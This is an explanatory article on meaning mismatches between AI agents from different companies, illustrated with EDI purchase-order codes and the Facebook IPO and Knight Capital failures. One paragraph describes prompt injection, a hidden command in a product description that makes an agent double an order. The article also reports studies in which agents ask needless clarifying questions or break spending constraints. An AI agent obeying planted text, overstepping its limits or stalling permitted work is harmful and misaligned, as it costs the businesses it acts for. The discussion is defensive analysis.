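# Meaning mismatches when agents from different organizations negotiate and transact

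## What a meaning mismatch is and why nobody notices it

A meaning mismatch occurs when the sender and receiver of a message attach different meanings to the same term and each acts on its own interpretation. Companies have run into such mismatches for as long as their computers have exchanged data. The problem now extends to agents, programs that decide and act on someone's behalf. Today's agents are usually language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to tools such as a payment service or a stock database. Two agents from different organizations can complete a purchase and each record a success, yet leave their owners with different understandings of the deal.

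### An order for bearings

In a hypothetical example, a pump manufacturer's purchasing agent orders 500 bearings from a distributor's sales agent. The order sets a delivery date and states that the vendor pays for the return of defective parts. It also lets the distributor restock the manufacturer's warehouse automatically, within a limit of $20,000. The sales agent replies with the status "approved".

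In the distributor's system, "approved" means that the customer's credit is good. The distributor still has to check its stock and confirm a date, so the sales agent puts the order in a queue and reserves no bearings. In the manufacturer's system, "approved" means that both sides have closed the deal, so the purchasing agent books time on the assembly line and withdraws an inquiry with another supplier.

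The two agents interpret "vendor" differently because each company uses the word for whoever sells to it. The manufacturer buys from the distributor, so its agent expects the distributor to take back faulty bearings. The distributor buys from the firm that makes the bearings, so its agent treats the return clause as that firm's responsibility and sets aside no money for returns.

The manufacturer meant the limit as a monthly total, and its agent has budgeted for that amount. The sales agent applies the limit to each shipment and sends several in a month, each under 20,000 dollars.

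None of these readings is careless. Each follows the ordinary usage of the company that holds it.

### Format and meaning

A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. In this transaction, the principals are the manufacturer and the distributor. Each one's counterparty is the other company or its agent. The agents communicate through a protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for which messages they may send, in what order and in what format. A schema specifies which fields a message has and which values each field may take.

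Syntax is the form of a message, for instance whether the status field holds a permitted word. Semantics is what the message means, as a claim about the world or as an obligation, such as whether the distributor must fill an "approved" order. Pragmatics is what the sender is doing by sending the message in a given situation. A sender who writes "Can you ship 500 by Friday?" may be asking about capacity or placing an order, and the recipient cannot tell which from the words alone.

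Software engineers have long had better tools for matching the form of data than for matching its meaning. *Semantic Integration (COIN Project)*, a 2002 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on combining databases, distinguished differences in structure, which schema integration addresses, from differences in meaning. It gave "price" as an example of a word whose meaning remains open. *Constitutive Interoperability* (Chopra and Singh, 2008) extended the point to agents that do business: two agents may agree on text encoding, grammar and message order while their principals still disagree about what the messages commit them to. In this literature, a commitment is an obligation that one party owes another, and a message can create or discharge it.

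A schema check therefore passes in all three misreadings. Suppose the schema for the bearings order allows three values for the status ("received", "approved" and "rejected"), two values for whoever pays for returns ("customer" and "vendor"), and any positive number with a currency code for the limit. "Approved" is valid whether it refers to a credit check or a closed deal. "Vendor" is valid whichever company it refers to, and 20,000 is valid whether the limit is per month or per shipment. JSON Schema is a language for writing such rules, and its specification (2022) treats validation keywords as assertions, or requirements that a message must meet. These keywords constrain the data but can't check what either company means by it.

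The distributor could add a written definition of "approved" to the schema. That would help a careful reader, but a validator passes the definition along as an annotation and doesn't test anything against it. The current Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) draft, *JSON Schema* (2026), warns that annotations may be only "as true as" the input. The distributor could also split the limit into an amount and a period. This would remove the mismatch over the limit, though the companies would still have to agree whether a month is a calendar month or any thirty days.

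### What can differ between two readings

Database researchers were classifying such differences well before agents began to trade. Madnick and Zhu, in *Addressing the Challenges of Aggregational and Temporal Ontological Heterogeneity* (2005), separated differences in representation, such as the date 03/04/05, from differences in the concept behind a term. They added cases in which a category takes in different members and cases in which usage changes over time. Their scheme deals with data and leaves out promises, which Chopra and Singh's work on commitments supplies. Between them, the two papers suggest five things that can differ:

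- The thing referred to. A buyer asks for "the standard concentration", and the two sides' catalogues list different products as standard, an example from the blogger normalphd, in *Silent Semantic Drift*.
- The scope of a category. "MIT" includes the university's Lincoln Laboratory in one budget figure and leaves it out of another.
- The unit or basis of a number. The seller quotes a price in euros and the buyer's system records it in dollars.
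- The obligation a status creates. A customer takes a "quote" as a promise to send goods upon payment, and the merchant takes it as no promise at all.
- The time at which a word applies. The stock symbol "C" once meant Chrysler, and since December 4, 1998 it has meant Citigroup.

In the bearings order, "vendor" differs in the thing referred to, "limit" in the basis of a number and "approved" in the obligation.

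Even a number can mean different things to different organizations, as Madnick and Zhu's main example shows. Within minutes on the same day, four financial information services gave the price-earnings ratio of the carmaker DaimlerChrysler as 5.57, 7.46, 11.6 and 19.19. All four were correct. The ratio divides the share price by earnings, and the services counted earnings over different periods. One used only the last quarter, while a full year could mean the last twelve months, the calendar year or the fiscal year. A trader who saw 19.19 from one service yesterday and 5.57 from another today might buy heavily, because a low ratio often signals a bargain, even though nothing about the company had changed. Some of the services published glossaries, but these defined the ratio only as price divided by earnings, which is true of all four numbers and doesn't explain why they differ.

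Trading partners can also differ on what a figure includes. Madnick and Zhu asked how much MIT buys from IBM in a year and how much IBM sells to MIT. The two answers should match but often do not. MIT's total could change considerably depending on whether it includes Lincoln Laboratory, which had a budget of about 500 million dollars, roughly as much as the rest of MIT. The two organizations may also differ on whether to count sales through retailers. Even within each organization, departments gave different answers.

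### Lies, inventions and planted instructions

A meaning mismatch differs from other failures that can leave a buyer with the wrong goods. If the sales agent reports bearings in stock when its own database shows none, it is lying, whereas in a mismatch each statement is true in the sense its sender intends. A language model may also invent a part number. As normalphd points out, a knowledgeable counterparty can catch that kind of error because it lies on one side and the other side has a catalogue to check against. An attacker can also take control of an agent by planting text in a message or web page it reads, such as a product description with a hidden command to double the order. A mismatch needs no attacker and can arise between two agents that serve their principals faithfully, even when the principals want compatible things.

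A company can deliberately exploit a mismatch that began innocently. Suppose the distributor learns that customers read "approved" as a promise and stop looking elsewhere. It then has a reason to keep the label unchanged, and if a customer complains, it can produce an internal definition that predates the dispute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls such differences "semantic divergence" and notes that the security organization OWASP already lists them as an opening for attack.

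### Why both logs show success

Companies usually monitor software for errors, and the bearings order produces none. The distributor's log shows an order received, a credit check passed and a status of "approved" sent. The manufacturer's log shows an order sent, a status of "approved" received and production scheduled. Every entry is correct by the definitions of the company that wrote it. An auditor comparing the two logs would find the same message with the same content in both. The companies first notice the problem when the assembly line has no bearings.

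Safety engineers know this pattern from physical systems. In a lecture on accident analysis, Thomas (2016) distinguished accidents caused by a component failure from accidents caused by interactions between components, which can happen even when no component fails. In one of the cases, the Boeing 787 battery fires, the software met all its requirements, but a power unit shut down various electronics, including the ventilation, when battery voltage fell, so smoke could not leave the cabin.

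Misreading a single word could cause the same kind of accident. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives an invented example with two agents in the same emergency response. One manages a power grid and reports after an outage that a substation is "stable". To grid engineers, this means the substation no longer risks a cascading failure but is still too fragile for a full load. The other agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to resume normal use, so thousands of them switch on their appliances at once.

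A meaning mismatch does more damage than missing information would. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (2026), a review of linked computer models of factories and equipment, compares an assembler whose records show a supplier's capacity as unknown with one whose records hold a wrong number. The first assembler can pause or ask, but the second plans confidently around the wrong number. Watching the supplier's behaviour does little to reveal the problem, because a change in the data may come from a change in the plant, in company policy or in the meaning of the term.

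Later messages can also make a mismatch worse. In normalphd's example, a buyer's agent asks about delivery, the seller's agent answers for the wrong product, and the buyer's agent confirms. The exchange looks like a clarification but entrenches the error. normalphd also argues that one mismatch in one message is not catastrophic by itself. That seems to understate the risk for a status like "approved", where a single message is enough to commit a production line.

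Most of the usual remedies for a mismatch are unavailable when the agents belong to different organizations. Inside one company, an engineer can read both agents' logs, run the agents together on test orders before launch, and cancel a mistaken shipment. Between companies, each side keeps its own logs, and its agent sees only the messages it sends or receives. Joint tests need the other company's consent. Reid and colleagues observe that once goods or money have moved, neither side can reverse the other's action alone and must rely on cooperation, contract or the courts. They also point out that public incident databases capture harms only after they become public. A mismatch that two companies settle quietly with a refund will not appear there, so it is hard to estimate how often such failures occur.

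### What language models change

Conventional purchasing software looks up a status code in a table and takes the action listed there. A language-model agent can also read the distributor's terms of sale, find that "approved" orders still await a stock check, and ask whether the bearings will arrive on time. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents, imposes no fixed vocabulary and lets a receiving agent ask for clarification before it acts on an unclear request.

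In practice, agents often fill the gap without saying so. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that language models given an incomplete request often settle on one interpretation and give a confident wrong answer. When told to ask, the models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to grade the questions agents asked a simulated user. GPT-5.2, since superseded, asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, the share of trials with too little clarification rose from 26% to 48% when the task failed.

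Good answers prevent only some failures. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how agents would perform if they received the information they asked for. The success rate rose by 15.3 percentage points when the goal of a task was unclear, but the answers did much less to stop agents from breaking constraints, such as spending limits. Agents with missing context broke constraints more often than agents with ambiguous context, and clarification narrowed that gap by only 0.1 percentage points, to 33.6.

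These experiments concern requests that lack something, but a meaning mismatch is harder to detect. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not determine what the agent should do, so the same request can be underspecified in one context and clear in another. In the bearings order, the sales agent's context includes the distributor's own records, which leave it no doubt about what "vendor" means. Even an agent with excellent judgement about when to ask might not ask here.

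Using the same model on both sides does not rule out mismatches. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, point out that further training, separate updates or different standing instructions can each change how copies of a model use a term. In their example, one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the sender uses the term more broadly than the receiver, the receiver misses cases the sender wanted flagged, and both proceed as though they were enforcing the same policy.

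People used to catch many of these discrepancies. *Discovering and Reconciling Semantic Conflicts* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 1997) noted that the methods then used to combine databases relied on people to detect possible conflicts. In conversation, people check their understanding all the time by nodding, repeating and rephrasing, which psycholinguists call grounding. A purchasing clerk who telephoned a distributor about an order did the same. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes noticing missing information and asking about it as natural in human assistants and underdeveloped in language-model agents. When agents handle both sides of a transaction, neither side has a clerk to check. Some transactions use agents on only one side. The software company Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but Reid and colleagues report that the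 suppliers are still represented by people, who can ask what a word means.

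## Electronic purchase orders: what "accepted" means

Companies automated purchasing decades before today's language models. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of standard business documents, such as orders and invoices, between companies' computers. The buyer's system sends an order, and the seller's system loads it without anyone retyping it. EDI standards specify each document's format in detail but leave much of its meaning to the two companies. For example, "accepted" can mean that an order is correctly formatted or that the seller agrees to the deal.

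### Numbered documents

The basic unit of EDI is the transaction set, a business document made up of segments that each hold data in a fixed order. The Transportation Data Coordinating Committee did the early work in the United States. British customs officials and a trade board developed a separate standard, TRADACOMS, at about the same time, according to Information Builders' *A Brief History of Electronic Data Interchange*. In 1979 the American National Standards Institute chartered a committee called X12 to write a uniform standard, which is now also called X12. The main international standard is EDIFACT. Its syntax rules became an international standard in 1987, after United Nations and American proposals converged, according to ISO/TC 154's *ISO 9735 EDIFACT Application level syntax rules*.

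In X12, an 850 is a purchase order, an 855 a purchase order acknowledgement, an 856 a ship notice and an 810 an invoice. EDIFACT uses short names instead of numbers, such as ORDERS for an order and ORDRSP for the response. These names appear in *Part I EANCOM® & UN/EDIFACT*, a manual from GS1, the organization behind product barcodes.

In X12, the pump manufacturer's order for 500 bearings might look like this. An asterisk separates the pieces of data and a tilde ends each segment.

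| Segment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ST*850*0001~` | Start of a purchase order, with control number 0001 |
| `BEG*00*SA*4471**20261102**AC~` | An original, stand-alone order, number 4471, dated November 2, 2026. The final AC requests a detailed reply that shows any changes |
| `DTM*002*20261116~` | Delivery requested for November 16 |
| `N1*BY*HARBOR PUMPS~` | The buyer |
| `N1*SE*MIDLAND BEARINGS~` | The seller |
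| `PO1*1*500*EA*14.50**IN*6204~` | Line 1: 500 units at 14.50 each, buyer's item number 6204 |
| `CTT*1~` | The order has one line |
| `SE*8*0001~` | End of the document, which has eight segments |

These eight lines leave out most of what the two companies need to know. The number 6204 comes from the manufacturer's catalogue, and the distributor must already have matched it to a product. The price has no currency because the companies agreed on dollars when they set up the connection. The companies would put the return clause and the $20,000 restocking limit in a separate contract.

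### An acknowledgement of form

When the order arrives, the distributor's system checks its syntax and returns a functional acknowledgement, called a 997. A draft in NAESB's *Electronic Data Interchange Trading Partner Agreement* (1998) describes the 997 as coming from the translator, the program that converts EDI into a company's internal format. The 997 can therefore go out before anyone in sales has seen the order.

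Walmart's guide for its trading partners, *997 Functional Acknowledgement*, includes a sample reply to an 850. The segment `AK2*850*0001` identifies the order, and `AK5*A` gives the result. `AK9*A*1*1*1` gives the result for the whole batch, with counts of one document included, one received and one accepted.

A 997 is in effect the result of a schema check, sent back as a message. Its code A, for "Accepted", means only that the document was well formed. The text of the standard, reproduced in Stedi's *EDI 997 Functional Acknowledgment*, limits the 997 to the results of a "syntactical analysis" and expressly excludes "the ability of the receiver to comply with the request of the sender".

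X12's own teaching material uses "accepted" ambiguously. In *Example 01*, a supplier called XYZ Aircraft Parts answers three purchase orders from ABC Aerospace with the segment `AK9*A*3*3*3`. According to the accompanying text, XYZ has "processed and accepted the three orders" and ABC needs to take no further action. Someone who knows the standard will take "accepted" to refer to the syntax, but a programmer learning from the example could reasonably conclude that ABC has bought its parts.

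Companies use "accepted" differently even when it refers only to syntax. The standard also allows "accepted with errors", which Walmart's guide leaves out. Walmart accepts or rejects each batch as a whole, so it can reject an invoice that has no errors because of a problem elsewhere in its batch.

The standard also forbids acknowledging a 997, since otherwise two computers could acknowledge each other's acknowledgements forever. As a result, the seller gets no message showing how the buyer's system interpreted the code.

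### When a buyer reads the 997 as a promise

Suppose a programmer at the pump manufacturer maps the 997's code A to the order status "approved". The order goes out at 9:00 and the 997 comes back at 9:02. The purchasing system then treats the order as a closed deal and schedules production.

At 11:00 a clerk at the distributor finds only 200 bearings in stock and sets the order aside to ask the factory for a date. If the clerk sends an 855 with a new quantity that afternoon, the manufacturer can still recover, as long as its software lets a later message override an "approved" order. If the clerk forgets, the manufacturer receives no further message and discovers the problem on November 16, when no bearings are delivered.

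The American Bar Association anticipated this case in its model agreement for companies that trade by EDI, published in *The commercial use of electronic data interchange* (Baum, Boss and colleagues, 1990). The text and its commentary are available as signNow's *Fill and Sign the Electronic Commerce & Electronic Data Interchange Form*. In one of the commentary's examples, a seller verifies receipt of an order with a functional acknowledgement but never sends the acceptance that the parties' agreement requires, so there is no contract. In the bearings case, the manufacturer's assembly line would be idle, and the manufacturer would have no claim under that order for the missing bearings.

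In the original bearings example, the distributor sent "approved" after only a credit check, so the message falls somewhere between a 997 and an 855. An EDI seller at that stage would have sent the 997 and would still owe the buyer an 855. Separate documents for receipt, agreement and shipment prevent the mismatch only if the buyer's software treats them as different.

### What an 855 can mean

A buyer that waits for the 855 still has to read the code inside it, because an 855 can carry different replies. Under the 1998 edition of the *Federal Implementation Guideline for Electronic Data Interchange*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the buyer specifies in the order what kind of reply it wants, and the seller answers with one of six codes. An order that requests AC, like the one for the bearings, can receive AC, AD, RF or RJ.

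The code AC means that the seller acknowledges an order with changes, which may include refusing one or more lines. Software that checks only whether an 855 has arrived would count a refused line as bought.

A seller can also send an 855 when the buyer has sent no order, to announce an order that the seller generated itself and has shipped or will ship, "as prearranged in their partnership". The distributor could use this kind of 855 when it restocks the manufacturer's warehouse automatically, and the manufacturer would then receive an "acknowledgement" of an order it never placed. Whether the shipment falls within the $20,000 limit would depend on the companies' earlier arrangement.

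The codes also changed between editions. In NIST's *Federal Implementation Guideline for Electronic Data Interchange* (1997), which covers an earlier release of X12, a buyer that requested AK received AT, "Accepted", if the seller agreed. In the 1998 edition, the same request receives AK, "Acknowledge - No Detail or Change", and AT is reserved for buyers who request AT. A seller using the older edition would therefore answer an AK request with AT. The buyer's software would recognize AT as a valid code and would detect the mismatch only if it compared the reply with the original request.

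Walmart's rules differ more sharply. ECGrid's *Walmart 855*, a copy of the retailer's specification as revised in March 2024, lists only two codes for the reply.

| Code | NIST, 1997 | NIST, 1998 | Walmart, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | Acknowledged with detail and changes | Acknowledged with detail and changes | Not listed |
| AD | Acknowledged with detail, no change | Acknowledged with detail, no change | Not listed |
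| AE | Not listed | Not listed | Supplier requests changes |
| AK | Not listed as a reply | Acknowledged without detail or change | Not listed |
| AT | Accepted, if the buyer requested AK | Accepted, if the buyer requested AT | Not listed |
| RF | Rejected with reasons | Rejected with reasons | Not listed |
| RJ | Rejected without reasons | Rejected without reasons | Supplier requests cancellation |

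All three documents call the code RJ "Rejected - No Detail". Under the federal rules, a seller that sends it has turned the order down. Walmart requires a second code with RJ that marks a request to cancel the order, which suggests that the order stands until Walmart agrees. A supplier that moved from federal customers to Walmart could send RJ and believe it had turned the order down while Walmart still expected a delivery.

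The Walmart specification also has no code for plain agreement. A supplier that intends to ship exactly what Walmart ordered has nothing to put in an 855, so not sending one presumably means it accepts the order. Under the federal rules, if the buyer leaves the request field empty, the seller should not send an 855, and the only reply marked "accepted" is the 997. Under the American Bar Association's example, silence after a 997 means there is no deal. An order followed only by a 997 can therefore mean agreement in one relationship and no agreement in another.

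EDIFACT doesn't settle what "accepted" means either. GS1's *EANCOM® 2002 S3 Part II* defines the order response as a reply "under conditions agreed between the supplier and the buyer".

### How companies settled the meaning in advance

Because the standards left so much open, companies supplemented them, most commonly with implementation guides that set out how a company's partners must use each document. According to IBM, such a guide defines the required fields, the codes that identify sender and receiver, and any rules specific to that partner. The Walmart and federal documents are examples. A supplier with ten large customers may have to follow ten guides, and this burden helped prompt researchers to propose formal languages for business messages.

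A guide can be unclear. In the copy of the Walmart specification from ECGrid, which runs an EDI network, the list of reply codes contains only AE and RJ, but notes elsewhere on the page explain how to use AC, AK and AP. ECGrid warns customers that its copy is only a base model and that they must check their partner's current version. A supplier that finds such a contradiction needs someone at Walmart to resolve it.

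Trading partner agreements gave these technical choices legal force. Under the American Bar Association's model agreement, a document has no legal effect until the receiving company can access it on a computer it has designated. Nobody has to look at it, and the commentary compares it to a delivered letter in an unopened envelope. Unless the companies agree otherwise, the recipient must then promptly send a functional acknowledgement, which is conclusive evidence of receipt. A seller that sends neither an acknowledgement nor an acceptance has no contract with the buyer but may owe damages for failing to confirm that the order arrived.

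The model agreement has no general definition of acceptance. The companies specify in an appendix which documents need acceptance and which reply counts as acceptance. For a purchase order, the commentary suggests either a shipping notice or a purchase order acknowledgement (an 855) that "substantively confirms" the terms. A rejection is also sent as an 855, so companies that wrote only "855" in the appendix could dispute whether a rejection counted as acceptance.

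Timing also affects whether an "accepted" order binds anyone. In the commentary's examples, an acceptance that reaches the buyer on the eleventh day of a ten-day offer creates no contract. Nor does an acceptance that is still waiting at a network provider when the buyer's withdrawal reaches the seller's computer. In another example, the seller points out in its functional acknowledgement (997) that an order has no price, but then sends an acceptance. This creates a contract, and the law supplies the price. Without an acceptance, even a perfectly formed order may not bind either company, because a 997 alone may not create a contract.

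Companies were slow to adopt such agreements, and there was no consensus on what they should contain, according to *Trading partner agreements* by the software company Infor. In 1994, the European Commission recommended a European model agreement to give companies a uniform approach and reduce their uncertainty about the law (text available at the legal site lagen.nu).

Companies also tested their connections before trading. Every X12 transmission has an envelope with a field for T (test) or P (production), so two companies can exchange trial orders without shipping goods. But if the distributor sends a 997 followed by an 855 that accepts the order, the manufacturer's faulty software will show "approved" and appear to work. The fault appears only if the distributor sends a 997 followed by a rejection.

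Staff handled problems that the documents and tests missed. The model agreement's commentary gives the example of a customer that has never ordered more than 200 pencils and suddenly orders 200,000. The order is readable, so the rules on garbled messages don't apply, but the seller can protect itself by reviewing the order before sending an acceptance. The commentary notes that an acceptance may be automatic or require human judgement, and it advises lawyers to check what level of approval each company requires. If the seller automates the 855 as well as the 997, nobody will notice the unusual quantity until someone has to arrange shipping.

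### What the set-up costs

Reliable figures on the cost are scarce, and most come from companies that sell EDI services. Orderful's *cost of growing trading partner backlog* cites a 2023 GS1 US survey in which connecting a new partner by traditional methods took 8 to 12 weeks on average. Rose's *EDI Implementation for CPG Brands* estimates that the work takes makers of packaged consumer goods 8 to 16 weeks, and that most of them pay consultants $75,000 to $150,000 for what they could do themselves for $15,000 to $30,000. Both companies have an interest in making the usual approach look slow or expensive. IBM, which also sells EDI software, says EDI takes a significant investment of time, money and labor, and that some customers make it a condition of doing business.

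These set-up costs make sense for companies that trade constantly. Spread over 10,000 orders, Rose's lowest estimate comes to $1.50 per order. For a company that wanted to buy 500 bearings once, at $14.50 each, the set-up would cost about twice as much as the bearings.

### How much trade still uses EDI

Fewer businesses in the European Union sell through EDI than through websites or apps, but EDI sales are worth more in total. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 6% of businesses sold goods or services through EDI, compared with 21% through websites or apps. *Marketplace Usage Across the EU* (Calviño, 2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that EDI-type sales brought in 11.07% of business turnover in 2024, compared with 8.39% for web sales. Eurostat's category covers automated order messages in general, so not all of these sales used EDIFACT or X12.

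Web sales are catching up with EDI-type sales, which haven't declined much. In 2022, EDI-type sales made up 11.2% of turnover and web sales 6.7%, according to Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024). EDI's share was highest in manufacturing, at 17.2%, and was 15.2% among large companies.

American figures look much higher but measure something broader. E-commerce made up 67.6% of the value of manufacturers' shipments and 35.9% of wholesale sales in 2023, according to official data in *How much of B2B commerce is digital?* by Net Solutions, a firm that builds online stores. The Census Bureau's *E-Stats Methodology* defines e-commerce to include any order placed over the internet, by e-mail or through an EDI network. Net Solutions found no current official figure for EDI's share. The last one, for 2000, was 88% of merchant wholesalers' e-commerce sales.

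### Why EDI works, and what strangers lack

These figures measure how much companies rely on EDI, not how often they misread each other's messages. Still, large companies probably wouldn't put so much of their trade through a system that regularly left them without goods. EDI's standards leave a lot undefined, but two established partners need to settle only the parts they use. Rose estimates that five document types cover more than 90% of retail relationships. Each pair can agree on what an 855 means for their own orders without finding a definition that suits every company.

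Most EDI also connects companies that already know each other. Net Solutions points out that an EDI order usually depends on both sides knowing the product identifier, the price structure and their commercial relationship. If there is a misunderstanding, the two companies have a reason to resolve it because they expect to trade again. Large buyers also simplify matters by imposing a single guide on all their suppliers. Walmart's use of RJ may be unusual, but a supplier that has learned it can rely on it for every Walmart order.

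Conventional EDI software also helps because it is inflexible. Once a programmer has mapped a code to an action, the program takes that action every time until someone changes the mapping, so a mistake that the companies find and correct in testing stays corrected. A successful test gives less assurance about a language-model agent, because an update may change how the agent interprets the same reply.

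Two agents that meet for the first time have none of the private arrangements. The manufacturer's agent might find the distributor through a web search, with no shared item numbers, no common guide and no appendix defining which message counts as acceptance. Neither company has tested the connection, and there may be no clerk to query an odd quantity. The agents can still use separate messages for receipt and agreement, which is the part of EDI's design that needs no prior relationship. They may also use the same public standard, though the federal and Walmart guides show how far two users of one standard can diverge.

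Language models could make some of the preparation much easier. An agent can read a guide in seconds, compare it with its own company's rules and ask about any differences before it places an order. That might make an implementation guide practical for a purchase too small to justify weeks of work. But the distributor would still have to publish a guide, keep it accurate and honor the answers its agent gave. If the guide resembled ECGrid's copy of Walmart's, the purchasing agent would also have to notice that the notes and the code list conflict, and the sales agent would need the authority to say which one the distributor follows.

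## Three costly failures: the Facebook share offering, Knight Capital and Mars Climate Orbiter

A misread purchase order can leave an assembly line idle, but some misreadings between computers have cost far more. Investigators have reconstructed a few in detail. In May 2012, the Swiss bank UBS bought about 40 million unwanted Facebook shares after its systems repeated orders that a stock exchange had not confirmed. That August, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers handled a signal in an outdated way. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because two organizations used different units for the same numbers.

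### Facebook's first day of trading

Facebook's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, was one of the largest in history. The company offered 421 million shares at $38 each, and trading opened on NASDAQ on May 18, 2012. NASDAQ starts trading in a new stock with an auction called the cross. Brokers send orders to buy and sell, and a program finds the price at which the most shares can change hands. Buyers who bid more than that price get their shares at the auction price, and buyers who bid less get none. NASDAQ then sends the brokers messages confirming which of their orders traded.

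The auction ran into trouble at 11:05 a.m. The program normally needed one or two milliseconds to calculate the price. It then checked for orders cancelled in the meantime and, if it found any, calculated again. According to an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, quoted in Courthouse News, each new calculation took in only the first cancellation that had arrived during the previous one. On a busy morning, cancellations could arrive faster than the program absorbed them, so it kept recalculating and never finished. NASDAQ had tested the system with 40,000 orders but received more than 496,000.

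The SEC (2013) found that NASDAQ's managers removed a few lines of code and went ahead with the auction without understanding the root cause. The auction finally went through at 11:30:09, and about 75.7 million shares changed hands at $42. NASDAQ published the price and volume, but the auction had left out more than 38,000 orders that arrived after 11:11. About 30,000 of these stayed stuck in the system for over two hours. The confirmations also failed to go out, and trading continued while brokers waited for them until 1:50 p.m.

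UBS was a market maker in Facebook shares, meaning that it stood ready to buy and sell them. UBS (2012) reported in its second-quarter results that its systems, which were designed to make sure clients' orders went through, entered orders several times before NASDAQ's confirmations arrived. In effect, the systems treated a missing confirmation as a sign that an order had not been executed. NASDAQ eventually filled all the orders, including the repeats.

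Suppose a client asks UBS for 1,000 shares. UBS's system sends the order, receives no confirmation and sends it twice more. At 1:50 p.m. three confirmations arrive, leaving UBS with 3,000 shares, 2,000 more than the client wants.

In *NASDAQ OMX Grp., Inc. v. UBS Sec., LLC*, Judge Raggi (2014) summarized UBS's later legal claim, which described a second way the bank acquired unwanted shares. UBS accepted cancellations for purchases that had already gone through. According to the claim, the bank held about 40.2 million unintended shares by the end of the day.

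UBS reported a loss of 349 million Swiss francs. In a letter to the SEC, the bank's general counsel for the Americas, Shelton (2012), gave the equivalent as $357 million, or nearly $9 per unwanted share. Shelton explained that the share price fell rapidly that day and in the following weeks. NASDAQ's *Form 19b-4* (2012), a proposal to compensate brokers, gave $40.527 as the average price in the 45 minutes after the confirmations arrived. If UBS had bought all its surplus shares at $42 and sold them at that average, it would have lost about $59 million. That estimate is probably too low, since selling 40 million shares so quickly would have pushed the price down, but much of the loss still seems to have come from the falling price after the confirmations arrived.

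### What silence meant

UBS blamed NASDAQ. In a second letter, Shelton (2012) wrote that for nearly 30 minutes, brokers did not know that NASDAQ had opened trading without being able to send confirmations. NASDAQ had never done this before. Shelton argued that brokers build their systems around an exchange's standard protocols, and that NASDAQ had switched to an untested alternative without telling them.

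NASDAQ answered that most brokers could have worked out the result. The auction price was public, so buyers should have assumed that their orders had traded if they had offered more than $42, and had not if they had offered less. NASDAQ conceded only that buyers who had offered exactly $42 could not have known. It therefore expected brokers with offers above $42 to take its silence to mean "executed", the opposite of how UBS's systems interpreted it.

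Two of NASDAQ's own examples show the weakness of this argument. One broker enters an order at 11:05 to buy 1,000 shares at up to $42.50, and it trades in the auction. Another broker enters an identical order at 11:15, and it doesn't trade, because the auction included only orders received before 11:11. Neither broker could have known about the cut-off, and both hear nothing until 1:50. NASDAQ's rule gives the right answer only for the first order.

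Without confirmations, the status of the orders was unknown. Software with a separate status for unknown orders could have held each one and alerted a trader. UBS's systems apparently had no such status, or did not use it to stop further orders. EDI partners can agree in advance what it means when no message follows an acknowledgement, but neither company cited a rule for an exchange that opened trading without sending confirmations.

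NASDAQ offered to pay brokers up to $62 million in total. For some orders that brokers had let customers cancel, it would cover 70% of the qualifying loss, because the brokers had chosen not to wait for confirmations. It excluded losses caused by brokers' own system failures, which ruled out most of UBS's claim. UBS replied that its systems had failed only because the confirmations were missing. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 4626* (2013) records NASDAQ's answer that the fund was not for "specific members' individual problems". But Citigroup described a similar problem, writing that some investors had placed redundant orders because they believed the earlier ones weren't going through.

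The SEC approved the fund because NASDAQ would have paid far less under its existing rules. In May 2013 the SEC also fined NASDAQ $10 million for breaking its own rules. UBS turned down the fund and sought arbitration, but in 2014 an appeals court upheld an order blocking the arbitration. The court decided where UBS could bring its claim but not who had caused the loss.

NASDAQ and UBS both had chances to prevent the failure. NASDAQ officials noticed just before the auction that their totals didn't match but did not follow up. They also refused to halt trading after a large market maker asked for time to work out its exposure, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. A prompt warning not to resend orders might have helped brokers whose staff could intervene. UBS ran software that could buy tens of millions of surplus shares without finding out whether the first orders had gone through.

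### Knight Capital

Knight Capital also lost $35.4 million in the Facebook offering, according to a note in Shelton's first letter. Less than eleven weeks later, on August 1, it lost about thirteen times as much through a fault of its own. This second failure took place entirely inside Knight, but it is relevant to trade between organizations because it shows what can happen to a shared symbol when two computers run different versions of the same software.

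Knight filled customers' orders using a router called SMARS, which split each "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

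In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Orders for the program carried a flag, a marker that is either on or off. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers. Feldman's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, notes that no second technician checked the work.

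When the market opened on August 1, the flag meant "use the new program" on seven servers and "start Power Peg" on the eighth. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the eighth server bought them 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but without a working counter it kept buying. According to the SEC's findings in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, another part of Knight's system recognized that the parent orders were complete but didn't pass that information to the router.

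According to the SEC's 2013 *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, or nearly 19,000 trades per order. The trades covered 154 stocks and more than 397 million shares. Courthouse News reported that Knight was left with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, so it owned far more of these shares than it had meant to buy. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

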